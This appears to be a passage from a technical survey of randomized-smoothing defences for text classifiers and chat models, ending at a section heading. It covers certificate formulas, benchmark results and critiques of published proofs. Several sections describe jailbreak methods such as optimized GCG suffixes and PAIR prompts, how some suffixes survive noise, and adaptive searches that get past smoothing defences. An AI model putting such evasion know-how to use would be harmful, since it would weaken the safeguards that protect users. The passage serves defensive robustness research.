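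If the noise instead masks each word independently with probability λ, it hides all k changed words with probability λᵏ, and the guaranteed score is p − (1 − λᵏ). This is nearly the same expression as for uniform replacement from a large vocabulary, so masking certifies no more changes from the same votes, but it makes high scores easier to reach. Masking must still hide more than half of the text to certify one change, and just over 87% to certify five.

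Image classifiers can stay accurate when most pixels are hidden. On MNIST, a smoothed classifier that used 45 of the 784 pixels in each copy was about 97% accurate. Its median certified radius was 8 pixels, so at least half of the test images were correctly classified and certified against 8 pixel changes. The median was 4 for the random replacement method of Lee and colleagues. On ImageNet, the medians were 16 for masking and 1 for random replacement.

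Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, applied masking to text in a method called RanMASK. It suits BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which are trained to predict masked words. On AG News, RoBERTa was 96.2% accurate with 40% of the words masked and still 91.1% accurate with 90% masked, which leaves only four words visible in a typical 38-word item. On SST2, which contains shorter sentences from film reviews, accuracy was 81.4% with 80% masked but 49.6%, no better than guessing, with 90% masked. This may be because a sentence's sentiment can depend on a single word, while many different words can indicate a news item's topic.

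The reported median radii are five words on AG News and two on SST2, but they come from a weaker test than Levine and Feizi's. Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor β, the probability that the base classifier is right on copies of the original text that leave at least one attacked position visible. The inequality is correct for any given attack, but β depends on which words the attacker chooses, and Zeng and colleagues estimate it from random positions and then set it equal to p. Setting β to p lowers the required score in the 100-token example from 0.916 to 0.857.

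The shortcut of setting β = p can fail. Suppose "love" is the only positive word in a review, and the noise masks 60% of the words. A classifier that is always right when it sees "love", and right 80% of the time otherwise, has a score of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. With β = p, the test gives 0.88 − 0.88 × 0.4 = 0.528, which certifies the review against one change. But if an attacker replaces "love" with a synonym that the classifier takes for a negative word, the classifier gets every copy that shows the synonym wrong. The correct class's score falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is below the 0.5 it needs to win. For this attack β is 1, and the strict test would not have certified the review.

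The published radii also appear to be one word too high. The procedure increases the number of changed words until the test fails, then returns that number instead of the last one that passed. This would explain why Zeng and colleagues report a median of one word on SST2 with only 20% of the words masked. At that rate, a changed word stays visible in about 80% of the copies, so even a perfect score fails the test. *MaskPure* (2024), a variant that also sets β to p, reports one word with 10% masked, which is impossible for the same reason.

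Masking helps against actual attacks, regardless of how useful its certificates are. The synonym attack TextFooler reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on AG News to 15.8% without RanMASK and 55.1% with it. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, reduced accuracy to 33.0% without RanMASK and 57.5% with it. *RobustMask* (2025) extends the approach to models that rank texts.

### Deletion

A certificate based on Hamming distance does not cover inserted words, because Hamming distance is defined only for texts of the same length. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, also works for texts of different lengths. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) certifies robustness within a given edit distance by deleting each word independently with probability p_del and joining the remaining words.

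If an attacker inserts one word, the noise deletes it again with probability p_del. What remains then has exactly the same distribution as a noisy copy of the original, so the winning class keeps at least p_del times its score. A substitution can do more damage, because it also removes a word that some copies of the original contained. After r substitutions the class keeps at least p − (1 − p_delʳ), as with independent masking, while the runner-up can gain up to 1 − p_delʳ. No other mixture of r edits is worse. If the top two scores are p_A and p_B, the certified radius is therefore

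r = log(1 − (p_A − p_B)/2) / log(p_del), rounded down.

With a deletion rate (p_del) of 90% and scores of 0.95 and 0.05, the formula gives 5.67, so the certificate covers five edits. Even with a unanimous vote, it would cover only six. The maximum is three edits at a deletion rate of 80% and thirteen at 95%.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa on five datasets and chose the best of three deletion rates for each:

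| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

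The radius of six for spam and unreliable news is the largest that 90% deletion can certify, so the noise limits the radius there, not the classifier. At 99% deletion, an average email in the spam collection shrinks to about two words, yet accuracy was still 84.19% and the median radius rose to 25. Spam in this collection is evidently recognisable from almost any few of its words. Film reviews are less redundant, and 99% deletion lowered accuracy on them to 68.02%. On AG News, accuracy fell to 25.05%, about what guessing among the four topics would give.

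When Huang and colleagues ran RanMASK on the same data, its median radii were about the same as CERT-ED's. RanMASK's median radii on AG News were 2, 4 and 4 at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, each lower by one than the value Zeng and colleagues had published. At equal radii, the edit-distance certificate is stronger because it covers insertions and deletions as well as all the substitutions covered by the Hamming certificate. Deletion is also about three times as fast as masking, because the model reads short texts instead of long rows of mask symbols.

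Under attacks that only substitute or misspell words, CERT-ED kept more of its accuracy than RanMASK on every dataset. Results were mixed for attacks that also insert words. Under the Clare attack on AG News, CERT-ED was 67.9% accurate and RanMASK 77.3%. Huang and colleagues attribute this gap to their ten-minute time limit, which let Clare query the faster CERT-ED 8,891 times on average and RanMASK 4,253 times.

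Deletion noise also makes the most probable failure rather unhelpful. When the deletion rate is above one half, the single most likely outcome is that every word is deleted. At a rate of 90%, this happens to 1.8% of the copies of a 38-word text. The base classifier gives the empty text some fixed label, so the empty text is usually the most probable failing copy of a text from any other class, and we learn nothing from it about where the classifier is weak.

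### Adapting the deletion rate to length

A fixed deletion rate suits texts of average length. Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and remain recognisable, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with length. It uses a minimum rate for short texts and 1 − k/n for longer ones, where n is the number of words, so that about k words of any longer text remain. With k = 22 and a minimum of 90%, for example, a 456-word email loses about 95% of its words, and the maximum number of substitutions the vote could certify rises from 6 to 14.

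The proof becomes harder because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate. A noisy copy that both the original and attacked texts can produce then has a different probability under each, and the ratio depends on the number of words in the copy. To find the worst base classifier, the method sorts the copies by length and assigns correct answers to those that lose the most probability after the attack, until their total probability reaches the observed score. Lee and colleagues used the same sorting argument for random replacement. The algorithm repeats the calculation for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions at each radius, and stops at the first combination that could change the answer.

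A second version, AdaptDel+, also searches for the best number of retained words in each range of text lengths. On Yelp reviews, SpamAssassin, IMDB and LUN, the adaptive methods increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 2%. The median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to roughly four more edits, judging by CERT-ED's results for spam, where six edits cover about 10³⁹ texts and ten cover about 10⁶⁷.

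Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance only approximates similarity of meaning. Inserting "not" takes one edit and can reverse a review's meaning, while a paraphrase that preserves the meaning may take twenty edits.

### Gaussian noise on embeddings

The Text-CRS framework of Zhang and colleagues uses ranked synonyms to certify substitutions, and different noise for reordering, deletion and insertion. It represents a text as a list of embeddings, padded or cut to a fixed length, and an order in which to read them. For reordering, it shuffles words within groups, and the certificate holds up to a limit on the total number of places the words move. For deletion, it shuffles the whole text and sets each embedding to zero with a fixed probability between 30% and 70%. For insertion, it shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in every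 embedding.

The Gaussian part uses the theorem of Cohen and colleagues unchanged, so the smoothed answer is constant for every change to the list of embeddings whose Euclidean length is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Zhang and colleagues estimate p_A and p_B, the probabilities of the top two classes, from 100,000 noisy copies of the input at 99.9% confidence. Even if the model assigns every copy to the same class, they can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.99993, so the certified radius R can't exceed 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

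Zhang and colleagues used σ between 0.1 and 0.3 for a small recurrent network with GloVe word vectors, and between 0.5 and 1.5 for BERT. As σ increased over these ranges, certified accuracy for insertion on IMDB fell from 82.2% to 71.4% with GloVe and from 90.8% to 84.0% with BERT. These percentages are reported without a minimum radius, so they do not show how large an insertion the certificates cover. Training with so much noise is difficult. At σ = 1.5, BERT initially reached only 50% accuracy on IMDB. Starting from a model already trained with σ = 0.1 raised this to 84%.

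Huang and colleagues left Text-CRS out of their CERT-ED comparison because its certificates do not guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary edit in a text of more than two words. This is because the shuffling certificate limits the total distance that words can move. Inserting a word at the start of an n-word text moves the other words one place each, and Text-CRS counts a further n − 1 places for the inserted word, for a total of 2(n − 1). The certified limit cannot exceed n, which is smaller than 2(n − 1) when n is above two. The objection holds for the certificate as stated, but the smoothed classifier is more robust than the certificate shows. The noise shuffles the whole text uniformly, so the original order has no effect on the vote, and a certificate could drop the limit on movement. Whether an insertion is safe would then depend only on the embedding radius.

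*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) adds Gaussian noise at the hidden layers as well. Its formula for the radius, as printed, has the first layer's noise level in the denominator, so the radius would grow without limit as that noise vanished. This cannot be right, and it contradicts the formula the paper quotes from Cohen and colleagues. The noise still helped in practice. Averaged over three word-substitution attacks on IMDB, accuracy was 11.3% for an ordinary BERT, 50.1% for the paper's model without its masking step, and 65.1% for the full method.

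The text methods compare as follows:

| Method | Noise | Distance certified | Typical radius | Model calls per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues | Masks up to 90% of words | Words replaced | About 4 on AG News | 5,000–6,000 |
| CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues | Deletes 80–95% of words | Words inserted, deleted or replaced | 2 to 8 | 5,000 |
| AdaptDel, Huang and colleagues | Deletes a larger share of longer texts | Words inserted, deleted or replaced | Mean more than 50% higher than with a fixed rate | 5,000 |
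| Text-CRS for insertion, Zhang and colleagues | Shuffles words and adds Gaussian noise to embeddings | Euclidean length of the change to the embeddings | At most 0.4–1.1 for GloVe and 1.9–5.7 for BERT | 100,100 |

### What a distance between embeddings guarantees about text

A radius counted in words is easy to interpret, but a Euclidean radius of 1.1 has to be compared with the distances between word embeddings. If every word in a text is further than R from its closest alternative, the certificate covers no substitutions. The proof is still valid, but the changes it covers produce vectors that match no text. When R exceeds the distance D between two words, the certificate covers (R/D)² such swaps, because the squared distances at different positions add up, so doubling the radius covers four times as many.

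Zhang and colleagues give a cosine similarity of 0.788 for "good" and "excellent" in GloVe, so the distance between the two vectors is at least 0.62 times the length of either one. A certificate of at most 3.8σ can therefore cover the swap only if the vector for "good" is shorter than about 6.2σ, which means a typical value of less than about 0.36σ in each of GloVe's 300 coordinates. Certifying one exchange of close synonyms thus requires a unanimous vote and noise in each coordinate nearly three times as large as the word's own typical coordinate.

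That much noise need not make the word unreadable, because noise in 300 dimensions is spread over many directions, most of which have little to do with the difference between two words. But the requirement is much harder to meet if the attacker may use any word in the vocabulary, because R then has to exceed the distance to the furthest one. Jia and colleagues measured a similar loss on ImageNet. Their masking method certified that the correct label stays among the top three for 69.2% of images when an attacker changes five pixels arbitrarily. An earlier Gaussian certificate, converted from Euclidean length to a number of pixels, covered 9.0%.

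The size of R also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If a developer multiplies every embedding by ten and divides the weights applied to them by ten, the network's output for every text stays the same. Noise with ten times the standard deviation then produces the same votes and a radius ten times as large, but the words are also ten times as far apart, so the certificate covers the same substitutions. The larger radii for BERT therefore do not indicate a stronger guarantee than those for GloVe. Zhang and colleagues chose different noise levels for the two because the models' embeddings differ in size and number of dimensions.

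Stretching some coordinates more than others has a greater effect. The developer can again adjust the weights so that every answer to unperturbed text stays the same, but noise of equal strength in all directions now disturbs some differences between words more than others. This changes the votes and may change the set of substitutions that the certificate covers. In a reliability calculation, the measured scatter of each load and material strength sets the scale of its coordinate, so the distance β corresponds to a probability of failure in use. The Gaussian noise in Text-CRS is chosen for the defence, so its radius does not measure how often a failure will occur.

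## Smoothing the prompts of chat models

The certificates described so far protect a label such as "positive" or "unsafe". A chat model writes free text, and two harmful answers to the same request may not share a single sentence, so there is no most common answer to select by vote. Smoothing defences for chat models therefore add a judge, a function that returns 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and take the vote over the judge's outputs.

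The attacks differ too. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks leave the harmful request unchanged and append a long suffix optimized by a search program. Others wrap the request in a plausible story. A guarantee against two or three replaced words is of little use against either kind.

### SmoothLLM

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) began by observing that optimized suffixes are brittle. GCG, an automated suffix attack, succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. Randomly changing a tenth of the suffix's characters cut the success rate to below 1% in the best cases.

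The defence makes N copies of the prompt, picks q% of the characters in each copy at random, and replaces each of them with a random printable character. One variant inserts characters instead, and another replaces a consecutive run of them. The model answers every copy, and the judge marks each answer as harmful or not harmful. The vote is "harmful" if more than half of the answers are judged harmful, and "not harmful" otherwise. The system then returns a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the vote, so a tie returns an answer judged not harmful. The noise covers the whole prompt because the defender does not know whether there is a suffix or where it starts.

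To calculate how often this works, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is k-unstable, which means that the jailbreak fails if at least k of the suffix's characters have changed and succeeds if fewer have. Changes to the request itself are assumed to make no difference. Let the prompt have m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and let the noise change M of the m. The probability α that a single copy is harmless is then the probability that at least k of the M changes land in the suffix:

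α = Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), summed over i from k to the smaller of M and m_S.

This leaves out a small correction for random characters that happen to equal the ones they replace. (Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) where the formula needs C(m_S, i).) The copies are independent, so the number of harmless answers follows a binomial distribution, and the defence holds with probability

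Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2, rounded up, to N.

Suppose a prompt has 20 characters, half of them in the suffix, and each copy has four characters changed at random. The probability that no change lands in the suffix is 210/4,845, and the probability that exactly one does is 1,200/4,845. If the suffix is 2-unstable, α is 1 − 0.291 = 0.709, and a majority vote over five copies blocks the attack with probability 0.85. If the suffix can survive one more change, making it 3-unstable, α drops to 0.291 and the vote blocks the attack with probability only 0.15. More copies would lower that probability further, because voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy.

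SmoothLLM with more than six copies reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both models. Even two copies with 10% of the characters replaced reduced the success rate from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna. The defence was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes and revises a persuasive prompt in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

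The noise also lowers accuracy on harmless prompts. With 5% of the characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this loss by answering the unaltered prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. As described, it would let most attacks through, because the vote is based on the altered copies, but the model then answers the original prompt, which still contains the working suffix. The low attack success rates they report for this variant presumably come from a different rule.

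The judge can distort such results. For GCG, Robey and colleagues used a judge that counted every answer as a jailbreak unless it contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals. Under heavy noise, the model sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and the judge counted this as a jailbreak.

### Why SmoothLLM's guarantee is conditional

A classifier's certificate is computed from the observed votes on one input and holds for every altered input within the radius, however the network behaves. SmoothLLM's formula instead takes an existing attack and assumes how it responds to noise, without using the votes. If an attacker finds a suffix that still works after twenty of its characters are changed, the formula correctly gives a low probability of blocking it, but the theory doesn't rule out such suffixes.

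The k-unstable assumption of Robey and colleagues replaces the set of working suffixes around S with a ball of radius k − 1 in Hamming distance, just as FORM replaces the real boundary with a flat one. In both cases, the probability is exact for the simplified shape but can be badly wrong when the real shape differs.

Chen and colleagues set out what an unconditional guarantee for a chat model would require. Their most general option certifies the probability that a judge finds the model's answer safe, averaged over noisy copies of the prompt. They expect this to be difficult in practice, and the masking formula shows why. If one token changes, the guaranteed share of safe answers is at most λ, the probability that the noise hides that token. To guarantee that 99% of answers stay safe, the noise would have to hide 99% of the prompt. A narrower option certifies that the model does not begin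 its answer with "Sure", which many attacks try to elicit, but this does not protect against attacks with a different target.

They therefore certified the prompt detector described earlier. Its very low threshold is usable because a small share of "harmful" verdicts is enough to block a prompt. Such a low threshold would not work for a chat model's answers, since a model that answers safely only one time in 22,000 offers almost no protection.

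The defense against suffix attacks leaves the first ten tokens of each prompt unchanged, appends padding, and applies noise to everything after those ten tokens. With a quarter of the tokens replaced at random, a Llama-3-8B detector had an average certified radius of 6.41 tokens. Masking tokens instead gave an average of 6.57, close to the maximum of seven that the threshold allows. These radii count replaced tokens within the padded region, so they do not cover a suffix of arbitrary length. The study's attacks used 20-token suffixes. Certifying 20 replaced tokens at this threshold would require masking more than 60% of the region.

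If the noise replaces everything after the first ten tokens, the certified radius becomes infinite, since nothing the attacker adds there can reach the detector. Chen and colleagues call this result misleading. A short addition can change what a request means, so a detector that ignores all additions will sometimes be wrong.

A GPT-4o detector had an average radius of 3.84 characters, shorter than many English words, when SmoothLLM's character noise was applied to the whole prompt. This is the proven counterpart of SmoothLLM's guarantee, but it applies to the detector's verdict, not to the text a chat model writes.

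### Attacks that sometimes survive the noise

The assumption that every attack fails after k changes can be tested by changing more and more characters and counting successes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, did this with GCG and PAIR prompts on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate declined gradually and levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with k scattered character replacements, the fitted curve was

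success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

When the noise replaced consecutive characters instead, the curve fell more slowly and levelled off at 4.3%. According to these curves, no k is large enough to make every attack fail.

They therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε once the noise has changed at least k of the suffix's characters. The probability that one copy is harmless is then at least (1 − ε) times the earlier sum, and the binomial formula stays the same. In the 20-character example with k = 2, setting ε to 0.05 lowers α from 0.709 to 0.674 and the five-copy guarantee from 0.85 to 0.80.

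Kumarappan and Mehrotra also work through a realistic case, a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 24 changed characters per copy. A tolerance of ε = 0.05 requires k = 6 on the fitted curve. They recommend ten copies to reach a 95% guarantee, but their formula gives α ≥ 0.929, so two copies would already give a 99.5% guarantee because a tie counts as a refusal.

That figure is too optimistic to rely on, because the definition applies to a single suffix while the fitted curve averages over many. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive all noise and the other 95% never survive six changes. The average success rate after six changes is then 5%, as required, but the resilient suffixes succeed on every copy, so the defence fails on 5% of attacks however many copies it uses. For ten copies, the formula predicts a failure rate of about 0.002%. An attacker who can test suffixes in advance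 would keep the resilient ones.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt to the noisy copies during a query and acknowledge that their curves may not hold for other attacks and models. The revision makes the assumption more realistic, but the guarantee still depends on measurements of past attacks.

### Masking the user's text but keeping the template

A chat model receives the user's text inside a fixed template, together with instructions from the developer. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, adapt randomized ablation to this structure. Their method always keeps the template and a random share of the user's tokens. It hides the other tokens by blocking the model's attention to them, so the retained tokens keep their positions. Models trained on complete text perform poorly with such gaps, so Cheng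 and colleagues use "noise-augmented alignment tuning", which fine-tunes Llama-3-8B to make the right safety decision on prompts with randomly hidden tokens. The smoothed system then takes a majority vote between refusing and complying.

With 70% of the tokens retained, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, compared with 3.5% under SmoothLLM. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 94.1%, compared with 96.5% for the undefended model and 74.3% for SmoothLLM. A second table lists an accuracy of 67.9% for the same setting, although the paper describes both 94.1% and 67.9% as accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

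The reported certificates, with an average radius of 14.6 tokens under GCG at 70% retention, are wrong. Let ρ be the share of noisy copies that hide every token the attacker changed. The theorem and the certification algorithm require the gap between the two vote shares to exceed 1 − 2ρ. The proof gives a threshold of 2(1 − ρ), which is larger by 1 and matches the earlier results on ablation. A simple case shows that the theorem fails as stated. Suppose the model refuses every noisy copy of a harmful prompt, and the attacker changes one token to a trigger that makes the model comply whenever the trigger is visible. At 70% retention, ρ is 0.3, so the stated condition requires a gap above 0.4. The original gap is 1, so the theorem certifies the prompt as safe, but 70% of the altered copies show the trigger and the vote flips.

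Under the correct condition, ρ must exceed one half. The method then certifies nothing when it retains half or more of the tokens. It certifies one changed token at 30% retention and at most six at 10%, where MMLU accuracy falls to 34.2%. The published radii are too large even for the faulty inequality. With 100,000 copies, 99.9% confidence and 70% retention, that inequality cannot certify more than seven changed tokens. The measured drop in attack success doesn't depend on the theorem, and it may well come from the fine-tuning as much as from the vote.

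### Repairing the noisy prompts

SmoothLLM's random characters produce text unlike anything in a model's training data. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced them with transformations that preserve meaning, in a method called SemanticSmooth, where a learned policy chooses which transformation to apply. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its method damages each copy of the prompt with random changes to characters or words, then repairs it with one of seven operations, including spelling correction, translation, summarizing and paraphrasing. The model answers the repaired copies, and a judge decides whether each answer accepts or refuses the request. If most answers accept, the system answers the original prompt. Otherwise, it returns one of the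 refusals.

The repair can restore the meaning of a request without restoring the exact string that an optimized suffix depends on. On Vicuna, the version with a learned policy reduced the success rate of GCG from 95.2% to 0, of PAIR from 98% to 20%, and of AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines many persuasion strategies, from 80% to 38%. SmoothLLM reduced these rates to 8.6%, 52% and 52%. Vicuna also remained more useful with the new method, following 36.7% of a set of precise instructions, compared with 19.8% with SmoothLLM and 38.1% without a defence. Processing ten copies took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for one.

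The word "guaranteed" in the title refers to a bound on the vote. If a single copy leads to a refusal with probability α, then N copies give a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)).

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, this requires α to be at least 0.887. The exact binomial formula requires only about 0.70, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight.

The bound doesn't establish whether α is high enough for a given attack. Lin and colleagues connect α to the amount of noise q by assuming that α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq, and they call L a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, so it would give an upper bound on α(q), but the argument needs a lower bound. They prove that voting makes a defence more reliable if it usually succeeds, and their tests show that it usually does.

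### Text and images together

Some chat models also accept images, and a harmless caption can become hateful next to a harmless picture. Delattre and colleagues certify a detector's output when an attacker changes both. Separate certificates for the caption and the picture are not enough, as a small example shows.

Suppose a detector flags 95% of the noisy copies of a text-image pair and decides by majority. The text noise masks each word with probability 0.6, and the image noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. An altered word is visible in 40% of the copies, so changing one word alone leaves the detector with at least 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 of the votes, and the verdict stands. The verdict also survives any change to the image alone that is shorter than 1.645σ. But an attacker who alters one word and moves the image by σ can flip the verdict, even though each change is within its own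 limit. In the worst case, the detector flags none of the copies that show the altered word. Among the other 60%, it flagged 0.55/0.60 = 91.7% before the image moved and flags Φ(1.383 − 1) = 64.9% afterwards, which is only 0.6 × 0.649 = 0.39 of all copies. A joint certificate that allows for one altered word covers image changes only up to 0.42σ.

The general theorem uses the same likelihood-ratio argument as the earlier certificates. The text noise and image noise are independent, so the ratio for a noisy text-image pair is the product of the text's ratio and the image's ratio. A single cutoff on this product defines the worst-case detector. The result is a certificate in the sense of Cohen and colleagues because it holds for any detector and any attack method.

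The experiments used 400 text-image pairs built from hateful memes, chosen so that LLaVA-Guard judged the text and the image safe separately but unsafe together. For attacks that append tokens, the joint method certified an average of 3.07 tokens, compared with 3.26 for text alone. Its average image radius was 3.76 when it also allowed for one appended token, compared with 3.99 for the image alone. The loss is much smaller than in the example because the detector uses the low threshold of Chen and colleagues instead of a majority vote.

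These averages cover only the 100 pairs for which at least one method certified anything. With three appended tokens and an image radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38%, and with five tokens it was almost zero. Each pair took about 500 seconds on a high-end processor. The method also has a narrow target, because only 7.5% of the 1,680 samples in a broader benchmark were unsafe purely through the combination of text and image.

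### Attackers who know about the smoothing

Most of the attack results above come from prompts optimized against an undefended model. An adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, is a much harder test.

Robey and colleagues argue that GCG cannot attack SmoothLLM directly because GCG needs gradients, which cannot be computed through random character changes and a majority vote. They instead attacked a substitute that adds noise to tokens rather than characters, then tested the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These suffixes were no more successful than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is weak evidence of robustness, since they were not optimized against SmoothLLM itself.

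A lack of gradients gives little protection. Chen and colleagues built a suffix attack that searches against the complete defended system without using gradients. Against a filter that rejects unnatural text, it succeeded on 88.0% of prompts, compared with 42.7% when they added gradients back and 8.0% when they optimized against the undefended model. On three open models, the attack cut refusals to nearly 0% under most defences without randomness. With SmoothLLM, the models still refused 62% to 68% of requests, so the attack succeeded about a third of the time, far more than the 1% or less that Robey and colleagues had found for GCG. Chen and colleagues also counted refusals by key phrases, so some of these successes may be useless answers.

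They think even the remaining refusals overstate robustness, because noise makes it hard to tell during a search which changes help. They point out that 20 added tokens could turn a harmful request into one that a detector should classify as safe, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. Those tokens could change the detector's verdict, but they would not get a harmful answer out of the model. The broader point is still sound, because a failed search under noise does not show that no working suffix exists.

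Lin and colleagues tested adaptive attacks with PAIR, which needs only the defended model's answers. Its success rates before and after adapting were:

| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 52% → 60% | 6% → 8% | 24% → 28% | 34% → 40% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned policy | 22% → 28% | 4% → 4% | 14% → 16% | 24% → 22% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, learned policy | 20% → 22% | 2% → 2% | 10% → 12% | 12% → 16% |
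| Erase-and-Check | 6% → 12% | 2% → 2% | 6% → 6% | 8% → 10% |

Erase-and-Check, which removes parts of the prompt and checks what is left, resisted attacks best on three of the four models and tied on Llama 2, but it roughly halved Vicuna's ability to follow instructions. The small increases suggest that adapting PAIR to the defence helps it little, perhaps because a persuasive story still works when some of its text characters are changed. Lin and colleagues did not try an adaptive suffix attack, on the grounds that their defence has no gradients, but the results of Chen and colleagues make this a serious gap.

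Delattre and colleagues attacked their own detector by directly raising the probability that it judges a noisy pair safe. This probability reached about 74% at the certified limits and 90% with four more tokens, but an attack gets past the detector only if it exceeds 99.995%. The theorem rules out success within the certified limits. Beyond them, the attack failed largely because the detector's threshold is so low that it would also flag a harmless pair if it judged only one in 20,000 of the pair's noisy copies unsafe.

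## Whether there is a most probable failing text

Engineers can use one design point for several purposes because it is both the most probable failure and the nearest one, and its distance gives an estimate of the failure probability. With texts, the most probable failure and the nearest one may differ, and neither necessarily indicates how probable failure is.

The four definitions below, the twenty-token example and the calculations based on them come from reasoning done for this report. Findings from other work appear with the names of their sources.

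### Four candidate definitions

The most direct definition takes a distribution over texts, such as the prompts that users send to a chat model, and picks the failing text with the highest probability. Such a text exists whenever any failing text has a positive probability, even if texts can be arbitrarily long. Probabilities add up to one, so only finitely many texts can be at least as probable as a given failing text. For example, at most a million texts can each have a probability of one in a million or more. Several failing texts may tie for the highest probability. The result also depends on who sends the prompts, so it can differ between schoolchildren and security researchers using the same model.

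This definition does not depend on coordinates, because renumbering the vocabulary or rescaling the embeddings leaves the probability of every text unchanged. For a continuous variable, the point of highest density can change with the coordinates. For example, if the logarithm of a quantity is standard normal, the quantity's density peaks at 0.37, but the logarithm's density peaks at 0, which corresponds to a quantity of 1. Vořechovský (2022), in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, warns for this reason that the design point may not be the most likely failure under the original density.

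One can instead start from a given prompt and find the failing text with the fewest changed tokens (the smallest Hamming distance). Such a text exists if any text of the same length fails, but it is rarely unique, because distances are whole numbers and huge numbers of texts share each value. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a twenty-token prompt has about two million neighbours at distance one. If one in 100,000 of them fails, about twenty texts tie for nearest failure. The result depends on the prompt and on the tokenizer, which may split a rare name into four tokens and leave a common one whole. It doesn't depend on how probable the texts are.

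Measuring changes by embedding distance makes ties less common, because the distances are real numbers. Ties still occur when the same substitution causes a failure at several positions, since every position uses the same embedding table. Among actual texts of the same length, a nearest failing text exists if any of them fails, but which text it is depends on the scale of each embedding coordinate. Suppose that replacing "a" with "c" changes the first coordinate by 1, replacing it with "d" changes the second by 2, and either replacement causes a failure. The nearest failure uses "c". If a developer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and adjusts the weights to compensate, as in the earlier discussion of embedding noise, "c" is at distance 3 and "d" is still at 2, so the nearest failure uses "d" even though the model's answers have not changed.

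The remaining option is to convert the tokens into normal variables and look for a design point in the engineers' sense. A nearest failing point then exists if some failing text has a positive probability, but its position depends on how the tokens are converted.

### Twenty tokens

Consider texts of twenty tokens in which each position independently holds "b" with probability 0.1 and "a" with probability 0.9. The model fails on any text with eight or more b's. The failure probability is

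P = Σ C(20, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, summed over k from 8 to 20.

Each text with k b's has probability 0.1ᵏ · 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, so each additional "b" makes a text nine times less probable. The most probable failing texts therefore have exactly eight b's. There are C(20, 8) = 125,970 of them, each with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁹. Together they make up 86% of the failure probability, but each contributes only about one part in 147,000, so no single text represents the failure set.

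If "b" were very slightly more likely at earlier positions, the tie would break, and the text with b's in its first eight positions would be the single most probable failing text. It would still account for only about one part in 147,000 of the failure probability.

The distance-based definitions give the same tie when the starting prompt is all a's. The nearest failing texts are eight changes away in Hamming distance and √8 · D ≈ 2.83D away in embedding distance, where D is the distance between the embeddings of "a" and "b". The definitions agree because the example has only one kind of substitution, which is equally likely at every position. If the starting prompt already contains seven b's, 13 failing texts tie for nearest, each one change away.

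A second model fails only when the first eight positions all hold "b". Its most probable failing text is unique, eight b's followed by twelve a's, and again has probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁹. The total failure probability is 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸, so this one text accounts for 28% of it. The most probable failing text has the same probability in both models, and the nearest failure is at the same distance, but the first model fails about 42,000 times as often because many more texts fail at that distance.

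### From tokens to normal variables

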